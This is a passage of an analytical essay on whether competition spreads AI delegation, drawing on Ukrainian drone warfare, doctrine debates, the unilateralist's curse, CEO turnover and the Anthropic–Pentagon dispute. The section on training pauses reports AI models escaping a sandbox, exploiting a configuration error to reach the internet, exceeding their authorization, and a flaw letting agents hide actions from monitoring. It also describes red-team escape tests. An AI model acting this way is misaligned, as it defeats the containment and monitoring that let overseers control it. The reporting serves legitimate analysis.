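Some military uses of AI are easy to adopt, and others are hard. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) points out that a soldier in a trench can steer a commercial drone with a $500 payload into a $5 million tank. Almost any army can buy such drones. An army that let AI run its supplies and choose its targets would also need reliable data, engineers and secure networks. *Engines of Power* finds that electricity took decades to spread through armed forces, and that the armies that gained most from it had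 a strong civilian electrical industry to draw on. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its industry was too weak to exploit electricity fully.

If AI follows this pattern, weapons with some autonomy would spread quickly through imitation, while armies built around AI would remain rare for longer. The few countries that could build such armies would keep their advantage, and selection would have more time to work. A poorer country would fall behind even if its leaders had rejected the warning and wanted to delegate as much as possible.

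Armies also copy methods that have never produced a victory. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* identifies several reasons why American officers and officials expect too much of new weapons. Some are psychological, but two concern money. The services compete with one another for resources, and programme managers exaggerate to obtain them. Programmes are thus selected for their promises rather than their results. A manager who heeded an honest warning and plainly described an AI system's limits could lose her budget to one who did not. Delegation could therefore spread inside an armed force even through decades of peace.

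### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the standard example of a country that gave up an effective weapon. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades warlords were using thousands of gunners in their civil wars. After the Tokugawa family won control in the early seventeenth century, it restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and ordered fewer guns. Perrin argued that samurai despised a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan returned to the sword for more than two centuries. He hoped the modern world could show similar restraint.

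Historians of Japan have corrected much of this account. The Tokugawa and the regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and government forces used guns and cannon against the Shimabara rebels in 1637 and 1638. David Howell has shown that villagers owned large numbers of guns, mostly to protect their crops from wild animals. The demand for more and better guns ended with large-scale war. The Japanese did not forget how to make guns or decide that nobody should have them.

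The corrected story supports a narrower lesson about when states can abstain. Japan could go without improving its military technology because the Tokugawa had beaten their domestic rivals and no foreign power was trying to invade. One government could also enforce the restrictions across the country, so no regional lord had to fear that his neighbour was secretly stockpiling muskets. After American warships arrived in 1853, several lords began buying modern rifles from abroad, and in 1868 some of them used such rifles to overthrow the Tokugawa government.

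Schmookler says much the same about Asia in general. Its societies could continue as before while competition in Europe was producing stronger states, but the confrontation "can only be postponed, not canceled". Japan postponed it for more than two hundred years. Its government then fell, but the country copied foreign armies fast enough to stay independent and became a great power within about fifty years. A state that abstained from delegating to AI might likewise have time to start delegating later, if it noticed the competitive pressure early enough and could copy other states quickly.

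States face uneven military pressure today. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, while Ukraine has been fighting a larger invader since 2022 and cannot delay military decisions.

### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine has built a selection process into its armed forces. Under a scheme it expanded in 2025, combat units compete for equipment.

1. A drone crew hits a target, and a camera records the result.
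2. The unit uploads the video.
3. Analysts check the video and credit the unit with points, according to a published scale that values some targets more highly than others.
4. The unit spends its points in an online marketplace, where it chooses among drones and other equipment. The state pays the manufacturers.
5. The unit uses the new equipment to attack more targets.

According to press reports in spring 2025, units earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for damaging one, and could trade 43 points for a large Vampire bomber drone. The government has since changed the point values as its needs changed. It has offered more points for capturing a soldier than for killing one, because it can exchange prisoners.

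A unit's growth depends on how often its drones hit. In an invented example, each confirmed hit earns enough points for four small drones. A unit that hits with 15 of every 100 drones gets 60 back and shrinks, while one that hits with 40 gets 160 back and grows. A unit needs 25 hits per 100 drones to stay the same size. Real units also receive ordinary supplies, which keep the weaker ones going, but the example shows how equipment could shift towards methods that hit more often even if no crew changed the way it fought. The scheme also selects among manufacturers, because successful units decide whose drones to buy.

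A crew earns the same points whether a person or a computer chose the target. But if AI raises the number of hits, units that use more of it gain equipment, even if every commander in Ukraine believes that autonomous weapons are dangerous.

The requirement for video, by contrast, favours strikes that people can observe. A drone that flies without a radio link cannot send back pictures of its own strike, so its unit needs a second drone to film the result. The scheme is a clear case of deliberate breeding, as in Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs, because officials choose what earns points and can change the scale when they dislike the results. But they control only one side's rewards, and Russia's army still selects against Ukrainian units that fight badly.

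### What guidance adds when the enemy is jamming

In the most common form of drone autonomy in Ukraine, an operator flies the drone towards a target and marks it on a screen, and software steers the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Much of the gain comes from the software's ability to keep steering when Russian jamming cuts the radio link, which tends to happen as the drone nears its target.

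A Cipher Brief opinion article on the war gives $400 as its lowest price for a drone. At that price, a 15 percent success rate means each hit costs about $2,700. At a 75 percent success rate, a drone could cost twice as much and each hit would still cost only about $1,100. A unit short of money or operators would have a strong reason to switch to the more expensive drone.

The true gain from guidance may be smaller. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the crew's skill. If 20 to 40 percent already got through, guidance would improve results roughly two- to fourfold, rather than the fivefold implied by the midpoints of Bondar's figures. Crews may also save guided drones for clear targets such as vehicles in the open. No published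 trial appears to have compared similar crews attacking the same targets with and without guidance.

More importantly, the operator still chooses the target and the software only steers, so an army that insists on human choice can get most of the measured gain. Like most studies of firms, these figures therefore don't isolate the gain from letting AI decide.

A firm can keep its software as an adviser, but jamming may deny an army that option. If jamming cuts the link before an operator has found a target, her army has to choose between a drone that selects its own target and one that hits nothing. The growth advantage of delegation then includes the whole value of the strike. But both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect and which keeps the operator in control, though the cable adds weight and can snag or break. Where cables work well enough,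 an army gives up much less by keeping a human in control.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers creates a different pressure to delegate. According to The Cipher Brief, frontline units have 50 to 60 percent of the people they should have, and some only 30 percent. A Russian drone unit called Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone crews, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, wants to take operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and ultimately through full autonomy.

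Of these two steps, only full autonomy hands decisions to AI. In late 2025, armed ground robots held Ukrainian positions for 45 days while soldiers controlled them from safety and reloaded them every two days. This saved lives while leaving decisions to people. But a remote operator can usually control only one machine at a time, while a supervisor of autonomous machines can send out dozens. Autonomy helps an army most when it is short of people, so Russia, which has more people than Ukraine, has less reason to adopt it on these grounds.

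The shortage also affects review. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still check these targets and decide which to attack. At that rate, one reviewer working day and night would have about 50 seconds for each. The Cipher Brief warns that tired staff may approve recommendations they cannot properly assess. The wholesaler has the same problem with four thousand orders a day, but here lives are at risk.

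It concludes that modern combat inevitably distances people from control, but its own evidence is more mixed. Full autonomy remains rare, and most Ukrainian systems use AI to navigate through jamming or guide the final approach, while people still choose the target.

### Two strikes without an operator

Two reports in 2026 described drones that went further. The first concerned a 2024 test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that ten drones attacked a field there and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that his team expected everything in the selected area to die. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that the drones had lost their communications link, but it describes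 the deaths only as reported.

The public account of this strike relies heavily on the man who made the drones. He was in a position to know what they did, but he also had a commercial interest in their reputation. Even if his account is true, the strike was a test, and such attacks have not become routine in the two years of war since. If letting drones choose their own targets had given Ukrainian units a decisive advantage in 2024, they would have had strong reason to repeat the strike.

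In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras on board but apparently no antenna to contact an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter.

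Physical wreckage is better evidence than a manufacturer's claims, though Ukraine, which examined the wreckage, is a party to the war. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't show how much the software decided, because a drone that recognizes landmarks on the way to a fixed location needs no antenna either. If the operators chose the petrol station and the software only had to find it, they delegated less than the makers of the Bakhmut drones did.

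Neither case shows that delegation helped an army win. The Bakhmut report doesn't compare the drones with human-controlled ones, and the Zaporizhzhia drone missed its target. Together, the cases make it likely that both sides can build such weapons and that their commanders have been willing to try them. This supports the first premise, that organizations differ in how much they delegate, more strongly than the second.

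### Doctrine in London and Washington

Britain has required people to always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (1 June 2026) summarized a *Financial Times* report that defence officials were considering whether to lift this requirement. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

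This is arms-race reasoning. The official did not claim that Britain had lost a battle because of its rule, or that an army without such a rule had beaten one with it. So better evidence about adversaries or a verifiable agreement could weaken the argument. Governments were due to consider in November 2026 whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that used the same reasoning more openly. The strategy treats military AI as a race and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, and he wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. The demand for such contracts was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

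The strategy illustrates the difference between believing a warning and heeding it. Hegseth did not deny that imperfect alignment was a risk, but he judged that falling behind was worse. A more persuasive warning about alignment might not have changed the order unless it also changed his view of China. Issuing a strategy also does not mean that soldiers have stopped making decisions. A 2023 Pentagon directive allows weapons to select and attack targets under human supervision in urgent defence, such as protecting a base from a mass of incoming drones, and commanders have their own reasons to keep control in other situations. According to Semafor, a senior US special operations officer said troops must be careful that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

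So far, doctrine in both countries has been changing faster than battlefield evidence justifies. Selection may explain why cautious officials lose arguments within ministries, but fear of future selection has had more influence than selection itself.

### Why human judgment might become more valuable

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes people more important in war. In their account, AI makes prediction easier, and prediction includes filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a camouflage net is a tank. But a military decision also requires data, as well as judgment about what matters and how much. More images cannot settle, for example, how many civilian lives a bridge is worth. As prediction becomes easier, armies use more of it and so need more data and judgment.

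Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics and maintenance. In combat, the enemy tries to corrupt the data and create situations that nobody has seen before. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) similarly argues that most of AI's impressive uses have come from commerce, and that the conditions that make it succeed there may not exist in war, which is full of confusion and missing information. By this reasoning, an army that delegated as much to AI as a successful retailer does could weaken itself.

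If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, the growth advantage of delegation could be negative for many military decisions, and competition would favour armies that kept those decisions with people. Their argument shows that judgment becomes more valuable, but it doesn't show that armies need more people to exercise it on each attack. A general could set the priorities for a whole campaign and leave ten thousand individual strikes to software. AI systems also do more now than in 2022. Agents make some of the choices that Goldfarb and Lindsay assigned to people, although someone still has to decide what the war is for.

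Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

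The example could also support the opposite conclusion, since an experienced officer with excellent support gave the wrong order. Ramos accepts that an AI system might have prevented the error by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting the system give the order. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doubts that pattern-matching software can infer which. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in controlled airspace, where fewer things could be mistaken for a target.

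Ukraine's practice roughly follows this division. Its Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones in the air without a person approving each attack, but people still check the ground targets that the Avengers system finds. A navy or an air defence force might therefore gain from delegating decisions that an infantry unit should leave to people. Using a single growth advantage for the whole military would hide this difference.

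It is less certain that armies would learn from competition to respect that boundary. A unit that shoots its own soldiers finds out quickly, but an army whose drones mistakenly kill civilians may lose local informants or foreign support months later, and its commanders may never trace the loss to the decision to remove the operator.

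## What happens when leaders heed the warning

The British official who argued that adversaries would not keep a human in the loop meant that other governments would not act on a warning about autonomous weapons. The official did not dispute any such warning. Pessimists make the same argument about firms, and whether they are right depends on which leaders heed the warning and whether those leaders keep their jobs.

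### Every leader heeds, now and later

If every leader fully heeds the warning, the pessimists are wrong that competition would spread delegation anyway. No organization would delegate more than another, so competition would have no such difference to select on, as implied by Alchian's caveat that selection works only among actions actually tried. This holds however large the growth advantage from delegating could be, because no firm would have that advantage.

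For this case to hold, today's leaders must heed the warning, and so must the people who will run the same organizations in twenty years and the founders of companies that don't exist yet. Suppose every chief executive in an industry heeds it, a tenth of the firms change their chief executive each year, and one successor in twenty does not heed it. After twenty years, nearly 10 percent of the firms will have had at least one leader who delegates, even if no leader who heeded the warning changes her mind.

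Scientists have briefly come close to fully heeding a warning. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the researchers broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. But the moratorium lasted less than a year, and the microbiologists could expect to return to their work. A manufacturer that gave up delegation for good would lose the extra profit every year.

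### Newcomers who ignore the warning

Established organizations might all heed the warning while newcomers do not. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Then outsiders, the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive*, pieced it together on their own and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite.

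In business, a newcomer also has to win customers. Suppose the established insurers never delegate, and start-ups that do delegate take 0.2 percent of the remaining market each year. If the start-ups grew no faster than everyone else, they would need about 350 years to reach half of the market. With a growth advantage of 0.10, they would need about 39 years. Persuading half of the founders to heed the warning would delay this by only about seven years, because the other half's start-ups would still be growing.

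An established insurer that bought a start-up and put people back in charge of its claims would give up an advantage it had paid for, because the price would reflect profits the start-up earned without those people. Armies face fewer new competitors because new states rarely appear, but an election or a coup can still put someone in command who never accepted the warning.

Newcomers are also unlikely to be typical of the people who heard the warning. Bostrom and colleagues point out that someone who thinks an action is a bad idea may never develop the ability to carry it out, so the people who can act will tend to favour acting. An engineer who believes delegation is dangerous may never found a company to sell automated claims handling. Even if nine engineers in ten believed the warning, most of the founders could come from the remaining tenth.

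### The same forecast, different tolerance for risk

Now suppose that nobody is new and nobody doubts the warning. A hundred chief executives accept the same forecast, which is that delegating would speed up their own firm's growth and add slightly to a danger that everyone shares. They still differ in how much risk they will accept. If each has a 2 percent chance of deciding to go ahead, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.98 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or 13 percent. The chance that at least one delegates is therefore 87 percent. For *N* leaders who each have a probability *p* of going ahead, the formula is:

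*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, everyone wants what is best for all, but each person makes a random error in estimating whether an action would do good. If anyone can act alone, the decision falls to whoever makes the most optimistic error. If an action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four people would do so about 50 percent of the time.

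The agents in the original model differ in their estimates, whereas these chief executives share an estimate but differ in how much risk they will take. Applying the formula to them therefore extends the model, but the calculation is the same because it uses only each leader's probability of acting. It assumes that the leaders decide independently.

The chance that at least one leader delegates grows over time. If each of the hundred leaders had only a one in a thousand chance of delegating in any given year, the chance that at least one would do so within twenty years would be 86 percent. Whether the leaders decide independently matters just as much. If they formed ten groups, each deciding as one because its members followed the same adviser, and each group had a 2 percent chance of delegating, the chance that anyone delegated would be only 18 percent.

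Rivals can also become less cautious together. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told other scientists. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this triggered the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. He believed throughout that the weapon was dangerous, but he helped develop it because of what he thought a rival would do, which makes his decision an example of racing.

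A single exception does not always settle the outcome. An insurer that delegates makes decisions only for its own customers, whereas one person who publishes a secret reveals it to everyone. A better comparison is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits before him, and it took only one, but the damage came from how fast the rabbits bred. Likewise, the curse makes it very likely that some organization will delegate, which supports the first premise, but it gives no reason to expect that organization to grow.

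Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, and most of them work less well between competitors.

Sharing evidence cannot help leaders who already agree on the forecast. If nobody else wants to act, a leader could also take that as a sign that she is too optimistic. In one four-person version of the model, each person should act only if her own estimate is one standard deviation above zero. This corrects errors of judgment, but it does not address leaders who act because they mind risk less than others do, which is not an error.

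Deferring to a majority would solve the problem in principle. If each of the hundred chief executives has a 2 percent chance of favouring delegation, there is practically no chance that most of them will. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". But the people in their model care only about the common good, so they lose nothing they want for themselves by deferring. A chief executive who defers gives up growth and has to trust 99 rivals to do the same. A national law could force all of them to comply, but each government would then be in the same position as each chief executive was, and the most permissive country might host the delegating firms.

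The curse also works in reverse when an agreement needs everyone's consent. If a treaty against delegation required a hundred governments to ratify it, and each had a 2 percent chance of refusing, the treaty would have an 87 percent chance of failing. An agreement that takes effect without the last few signatories avoids this problem but leaves them free to delegate.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who acted alone may have done more good than harm in the past, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the past benefits of acting alone its main objection to their argument. The objection has less force here, because the argument about delegation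 assumes that the warning is accurate. If the warning exaggerated the danger, a leader who ignored it might benefit everyone.

### Believing the warning and changing nothing

Leaders may also believe the warning and go on as before, in which case the heeding rate *h* is zero. Executives have had little time to show whether they would do this with AI, but scientists have had decades to act on a warning about the size of their experiments.

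Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Small studies have low power, but they are cheap and quick. In a widely cited 1962 paper, the psychologist Jacob Cohen urged his colleagues to increase the power of their studies, and others have repeated the advice since. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011 and found that power did not rise over that period. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four.

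They built a model of 100 laboratories to show how poor methods could persist among honest people. The simplest version works as follows.

1. Each laboratory tests new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true.
2. A laboratory that puts more effort into each test makes fewer false discoveries, but it completes fewer tests.
3. Journals publish positive results and reject negative ones.
4. After each round, one of the older laboratories closes. A new one replaces it, copying the methods of a laboratory with many publications, with occasional small random changes.

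Nobody in the model cheats, and no laboratory changes its methods after it opens. The model therefore shows the effect of selection alone, in the sense used for firms, except that new laboratories also inherit methods from successful ones.

Carelessness can greatly increase how much a laboratory publishes. In the model, a careful laboratory starts a test in about 63 percent of rounds and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false hypotheses. A careless one makes a fifth of the effort, starts a test in about 77 percent of rounds and wrongly confirms 20 percent. Both detect 80 percent of true effects. By the model's formulas, the careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as many papers, but about 69 percent of its published findings are false, compared with 36 percent for the careful one.

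In the simulations, effort fell steadily and false discoveries became more common. Smaldino and McElreath then made half of all studies repeat earlier ones, and penalized a laboratory a hundred times the value of a publication whenever one of its findings failed to repeat. This slowed the decline without stopping it, because a few careless laboratories escaped detection and then outperformed everyone else. In 2023, Smaldino and McElreath reported a coding error in a related set of runs, in which laboratories could change how often they repeated earlier work, but the error did not alter the conclusions.

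Human review at a firm, like effort in a laboratory, slows the output that customers and investors can see but helps avoid errors that they may not see. If lenders based their financing mainly on output, firms with less review could spread through an industry even if all its executives were honest and valued review.

The model is stronger evidence than the historical record. Statistical power stayed low through fifty years of advice to raise it, but many scientists may have misunderstood the advice rather than believed it and failed to act. Smaldino and McElreath accept that their evidence on power is inconclusive. They also note that plenty of good science survives, partly because careers depend on the quality of research and the respect of colleagues as well as on the number of publications. New laboratories also tend to copy the methods of their founders' teachers, an unusually direct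 form of inheritance that a new insurance company does not have.

### Tony Dye's early retirement

When a laboratory in the model closes, its leader and methods disappear with it. A real organization can replace its leader and survive, so competition can remove leaders who heed the warning long before it removes their firms.

Tony Dye was the chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, one of Britain's largest fund managers. In 1995, when the FTSE 100 index of leading British companies was near 4,000, he began warning that shares were too expensive, according to his obituary in The Independent. In 1996 he moved about £7 billion of his clients' money out of the stock market, according to *Tony Dye* (2008), a blog post on his career. Share prices kept rising. In 1999 his firm lost more clients than any other manager and came 66th out of 67 in a ranking of institutional funds.

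By March 2000 the index had reached 6,400, and Dye's clients had missed an estimated £8.5 billion in gains. The firm announced that he had taken "early retirement", according to the *Daily Telegraph* obituary quoted in *Tony Dye RIP*. The market turned within a month, before the firm could change its strategy. In July, *Phillips & Drew tops pension performance table* (Cope, 2000) reported that the firm had risen from 63rd out of 67 to first in a single quarter.

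UBS, the Swiss bank that owned the firm, denied that he had been forced out. But a former member of his team, quoted in Marshall's *Cold comfort for Dr Doom*, thought it unlikely that he had left willingly, and the financial journalist Khan Phillips wrote that he had given in to pressure and resigned. Reports also differ on how much the firm's funds shrank. The *Telegraph* reported that they fell from £60 billion to less than £35 billion by the time he left, while BBC News reported that the firm's managed fund fell from £53 billion in 1998 to £47.5 billion a year later.

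Dye believed his own warning and acted on it, but selection worked against him both between firms and within his own. Clients moved their money to managers who still held technology shares, and then his firm replaced him, or at least let him go. He was right about the danger but about four years early. A chief executive who kept people in charge of her company's decisions could end up in the same position if the harm from delegation took ten years to appear.

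Dye's case is famous because the crash came so soon after he left. Other fund managers have predicted crashes that never came, and their clients were right to leave them. Dye's clients had reason to complain too, since in 1999 they could not have known he would soon be proved right. It is more telling that, according to the 2008 blog post, hundreds of managers who had bought technology shares along with everyone else kept their jobs after the crash. Alchian gave this protection from blame as one reason managers copy one another.

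Dye later returned to the business, running two hedge funds with more than €400 million between them (Coggan, 2005, *Tony Dye*). He had kept his opinions and found clients who shared them, but he controlled only a small fraction of the money he had once managed.

### What costs a chief executive her job

Research on large companies suggests that Dye's experience is not unusual. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates how many chief executives leave because their company has performed badly. Companies rarely admit to dismissing anyone, so the study compares chief executives' departure rates at different levels of performance. It assumes that the rate at the best-performing companies would have occurred anyway, and attributes any excess at weaker companies to poor performance.

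By this method, between 38 and 55 percent of all departures result from poor performance, about twice the share that earlier studies classified as forced. Even departures that researchers would usually call voluntary depend on performance. Each year, 6.8 percent of chief executives at the very best-performing companies leave this way, compared with 13.7 percent at the very worst.

The period over which boards judge performance matters most for delegation. Jenter and Lewellen found that chief executives' departures depend on performance in the latest three or four years and hardly at all on anything earlier. A chief executive who accepted slower growth now to avoid a danger ten years away might be gone before the danger arrived. If she delegated instead and it turned out badly, her successor might take the blame.

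If every firm in an industry heeded the warning at once, none would fall behind its rivals by doing so, but this might not fully protect their chief executives. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* summarizes a study by Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan of 3,042 firms between 1993 and 2009. It found that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive after share prices had fallen across her industry, even though she had little control over that. If investors marked down the shares of every insurer for keeping people in charge, some chief executives who had heeded the warning could lose their jobs even if their firms had lost no business to rivals.

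None of this research measured what happens when leaders heed the warning. Roughly half of chief executive departures are unrelated to poor performance, and human review may do little or no harm to performance in many kinds of work. A board that believed the warning could also tell its chief executive to accept slower growth and judge her accordingly. The research does show that a leader's belief in the warning is not enough if the people who can replace her judge her by recent returns.

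Doug McMillon, who stepped down as Walmart's chief executive at the start of 2026, said one reason was to let a successor lead the changes that AI would bring. His departure fits a mild kind of selection, in which companies choose leaders for their willingness to reorganize around AI. It is not a case of a company removing a leader for heeding the warning, because he was successful and favoured using AI. To establish that such selection is common, researchers would have to compare the views of departing chief executives with those of their successors across many firms.

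### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The leaders of AI companies have heard more warnings about AI than most executives, and have issued many themselves. Their actions in 2026 are useful evidence of how leaders respond to such warnings, although most of those actions concern building AI rather than delegating decisions to it.

In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing down. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic continued to warn about the dangers of AI, so its belief in the warning had not obviously weakened, but its response now depended on what its rivals were doing.

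Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned what a customer could delegate to an AI system. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of military contracts.

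Other companies took the work. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Those agreements show how little one supplier's refusal can restrict a customer that has several others to choose from, though they don't show that any of the eight now runs an autonomous weapon. Still, the Pentagon did not find Claude easy to give up. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

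The courts have since split. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of two designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, a point Popular AI considers central to the ruling (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, whether or not Anthropic had a hostile motive.

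On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

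The ruling could affect companies outside the dispute. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that it would discourage developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, a developer that agreed with Anthropic about autonomous weapons might keep quiet and sign the contract. By making an example of Anthropic, the Pentagon would then have made developers across the industry less likely to heed the warning.

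Anthropic has kept growing even though the government, a very powerful customer, punished it for refusing. The company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, the most any company had raised this way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Harris and Cho also report a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted.

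That counts against the idea that competition quickly eliminates anyone who holds back. However, Anthropic has many customers outside the armed forces, and it refused only two uses. A small company that sold only to the Pentagon might not have survived. Anthropic also sells AI systems to other organizations, some of which let those systems make decisions. Its growth is therefore weak evidence of how a firm would fare if it had people make its own decisions.

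### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorization.

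OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* includes the company's statement of how long the pause lasted.

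OpenAI stopped more than once while its competitors could have kept going, which contradicts the crudest form of pessimism, that no company in a race will ever stop. Shelving a finished model probably cost it more than a short pause did, because it had already paid to develop the model.

But eleven days is about 3 percent of a year, and OpenAI intended to resume once it had better safeguards. A company can pause like this many times without losing its position. Heeding a warning about delegation would mean accepting slower growth for as long as the danger lasted, which could be decades. The leaders who paused were also responding to incidents or test results showing that something had already gone wrong in their own systems. A chief executive who reads a general forecast about the future of human control has no such incident to investigate.

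Outside reviewers had reason to doubt that the repairs were complete. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its working systems, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. By then, the company had been training its most advanced models again for three weeks.

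## Which harms competition punishes and which it misses

Competition might restrain reckless companies even if their leaders ignore warnings. If delegating to AI is dangerous, companies that delegate should suffer disasters, and those that suffer enough of them will shrink or close.

Whether competition punishes a harm from delegating to AI depends on who bears it. Suppose an insurer lets a model settle claims. If the model pays thousands of fraudulent claims, the insurer loses its own money, which is internal harm. If the model rejects valid claims and the policyholders never find out why, they bear the loss, which is external harm. The harm is shared if so many companies delegate that courts and voters can no longer control what companies do, because an insurer that kept its claims staff then suffers as much as one that dismissed them. Competition acts on differences between firms, so it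 can punish internal harm, but it punishes external harm only if someone makes the firm pay, and it doesn't punish shared harm.

### A firm that occasionally loses 80 percent

Delegation may spread even when it harms the firms that delegate. In a hypothetical industry, delegating firms grow by 10 percent a year and cautious firms by 4 percent. But each year, after growing, a delegating firm has a probability *q* of a disaster that shrinks it by 80 percent.

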